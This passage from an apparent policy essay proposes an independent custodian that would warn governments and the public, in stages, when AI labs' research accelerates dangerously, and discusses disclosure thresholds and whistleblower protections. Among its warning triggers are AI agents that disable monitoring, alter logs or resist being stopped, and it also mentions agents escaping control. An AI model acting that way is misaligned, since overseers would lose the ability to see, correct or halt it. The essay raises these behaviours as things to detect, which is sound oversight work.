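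Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about telling governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. But Google decides whether its own safeguards have mitigated the risk, so a model could reach a critical level without Google telling anyone. The framework also includes "alert thresholds" set slightly below the critical levels, and it would be better to inform a custodian when a model reaches one of those.

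### How the public learned about Anthropic

Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has analysed publicly. In November 2026, however, the clearest statement went to investors. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a document saying that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model while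 the amendment concerns the company's direction.

American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks, and securities law punishes misleading omissions. A private company that wasn't planning to sell shares would not have had this reason to disclose its risks.

The outside warning also took time. On 5 November, METR published its concern about the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. If research was moving at nearly twice its earlier speed, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the old rate. METR needed much of the time to do the work, but a custodian with permanent access could have been faster.

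A custodian that waited for its best estimate to reach 2 would also have waited too long. METR's best estimate for Anthropic was just below 2, but if its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2, far more than a 10% threshold. Doubling is a good reason to tell a government in private, even though it isn't a catastrophe in itself.

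### What should trigger a warning

Legislators should give the custodian its own triggers, since a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Four seem necessary:

- a probability of at least 10% that a company's models are improving at twice the fixed baseline rate or faster, with AI plausibly a substantial cause
- AI agents that disable monitoring, alter logs or resist being stopped while doing research
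- a company that withholds records, removes access or stops measuring something it used to measure
- a public claim about research speed that the confidential records contradict

The second should apply at any speed, because people may have little time to regain control. The third is included because a company approaching the first has an obvious reason to reduce what the custodian can see. The fourth covers cases like Anthropic's public risk report, which METR found understated the acceleration.

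OpenAI made a similar proposal in September. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it included common measurements of progress towards self-improvement, rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI didn't want this to become a system for licensing or approving models, so reviewers could reach a worrying conclusion but have no power to act on it. Earlier that month, OpenAI also called for a law requiring companies to publicly disclose their progress towards self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

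### From the company to the public

Once a trigger is met, the custodian should widen the circle step by step. The thresholds below come from the rule at the start, with assumed costs for each audience:

| Who hears | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability needed | Deadline after the first written concern | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | – | Any unexplained signal | 1 day, then 2 days to reply | The signal and a request for records |
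| Second reviewer | 99 times | 1% | 3 days | All the evidence |
| Home government | 9 times | 10% | 7 days | The company's name, the evidence and any dissent |
| Other governments | 4 times | 20% | 14 days | The size of the speed-up and the confidence in it, without methods |
| Public | 2 times | 33% | 30 days | A short statement of the danger, the uncertainty and the next update |

In the earlier example, the jump in compute efficiency raised the probability to 30%. The custodian would tell the home government within a week and other governments within two, but it wouldn't yet tell the public. If a second independent signal then raised the probability to 77%, the custodian would publish. If the company's invoices showed that the jump came from an error in counting chips, the probability would fall and the process would stop.

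The custodian should go to the company first, because the company may have an innocent explanation. But it should secure the records before asking, and it shouldn't delay the next step to wait for the company's comments. If the custodian suspects deception, it should skip the company and go straight to the second reviewer.

The second reviewer should come from a different organisation, or at least from a team that didn't collect the evidence. It should look for mistakes but not have a veto. If one reviewer estimates 5% and the other 30%, the government should hear both figures and the reasons for the difference.

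These deadlines are too slow if AI agents are escaping control. In that case the custodian should contact the company and the government within hours, and other governments too if the agents might reach their networks. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for critical incidents would be a sensible maximum.

OpenAI has shown that a company can warn the public quickly. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It didn't wait to be sure, and it confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. But OpenAI was disclosing its own information, so it didn't need to break a confidence or fear losing access.

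### Suppression and panic

A government that receives a warning may prefer to suppress it, so the relevant legislative committees should get the same text at the same time, as with CAISSI's reports.

Publication after 30 days should also be automatic unless the government objects in writing. The committees should see any objection, and it should expire after another 30 days. The custodian could state publicly on the first of every month whether it has an unresolved warning, without naming a company. The fixed date would make a missing statement easy to notice.

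A public warning is probably less likely to cause panic than to leave people frightened with no idea what to do. Disaster researchers have generally found that people who hear a warning rarely panic and more often look for confirmation or ignore it. The custodian should therefore include in any public warning what the government and the company are doing, and when it will report again. Repeated false alarms would also lead people to ignore later warnings. Publishing a probability helps a little, because an event given a 40% chance may not happen even if the estimate was sound.

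### Racing, markets and lost access

A warning could make rivals go faster. Sam McCandlish's worry that details of Anthropic's speed-up would give others a roadmap is a reason to leave out the methods, which other governments don't need to understand the danger. But even without details, the news that automated research works helps a rival by showing which investments will pay off. The custodian can't prevent this entirely, but it can reduce the pressure to accelerate by telling other governments on the same day and inviting them to report on their own companies. It's doubtful that they would, and a government that thinks a rival is about to get far ahead may accelerate however the warning is worded. That risk is the best argument for a higher threshold before warning foreign governments.

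A warning could move share prices in either direction, because investors might fear new regulation or might see a company that has doubled its research speed as a good investment. Anyone who heard the warning early could profit from it, and the staged sequence would give dozens of people that chance over a month. US law already bars members of Congress and federal officials from trading on confidential information they learn through their work. The custodian's staff and reviewers should be barred from owning any shares in AI companies. Public warnings should come out when markets are closed, as important company news often does.

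The loss of future cooperation is harder to deal with. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Iran stopped voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost some of their access. In July 2025, after the finding of non-compliance and the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. An AI company could also stop cooperating, and it would lose much less by doing so.

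A custodian that expects a warning to end its access might therefore stay silent so that it can detect a much greater danger next year. That might be the right decision once, but the same argument would apply the following year, and the custodian might never warn anyone. METR and Redwood admitted that they thought about future invitations while drafting their OpenAI report, which suggests that even well-intentioned evaluators feel this pressure. The law can remove most of it by making access compulsory. Until then, the custodian should treat a company's withdrawal as a trigger and announce it, so that withdrawing draws attention to the company.

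### Warning without permission

Someone inside the custodian may conclude that its leaders are withholding a warning. In the United States, that person's protection depends on who employs them and whom they tell.

Most federal employees can lawfully disclose what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a journalist unless the information is classified or a statute specifically prohibits its release. In 2003, soon after the government warned of a hijacking plot, an air marshal named Robert MacLean told a reporter that it planned to save money by removing marshals from some long-distance flights. His agency dismissed him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in his favour because only the agency's regulations, and no statute, had prohibited the disclosure.

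Under the ruling, a statute requiring strict secrecy from the custodian of acceleration evidence, as companies would want, might remove the protection that saved MacLean. Staff could still go to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. The statute should also name the congressional committees staff may go to and specify when, if ever, staff may go to the public.

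Employees of a nonprofit have less protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A dangerous acceleration might be legal, so an evaluator who reported one could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and few people could afford to fight the lawsuit.

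British law is somewhat broader. It can protect a worker who goes to the press about an "exceptionally serious" failure, if doing so is reasonable and the worker isn't seeking personal gain. The protection doesn't apply if the disclosure is itself a crime, which it could be for a civil servant covered by the Official Secrets Act.

Company staff may notice a problem before the custodian does. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, accept anonymous reports of violations of its policy, and protect those who make them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments are useful, but reports go to people inside the company, and the reporting system covers only violations of Anthropic's own policy. It does not cover an employee's concern that the company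 is moving dangerously fast while following that policy.

A new law could protect assessors who disclose a concern after the custodian misses a deadline. If an assessor recorded a concern and the government hadn't received it within seven days, the assessor could take it to the committees without anyone's permission. After 30 days without a public statement or a written objection, the assessor could publish a summary that left out the methods. This would give leaders who wanted to control the message a strong reason to meet the deadlines.

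The law should protect anyone who warns on reasonable grounds, even if the danger turns out not to be real. When the danger is 30% likely, seven out of ten honest warnings will be wrong. Staff who could lose their jobs over a false alarm would wait for certainty, which the custodian itself isn't supposed to need.
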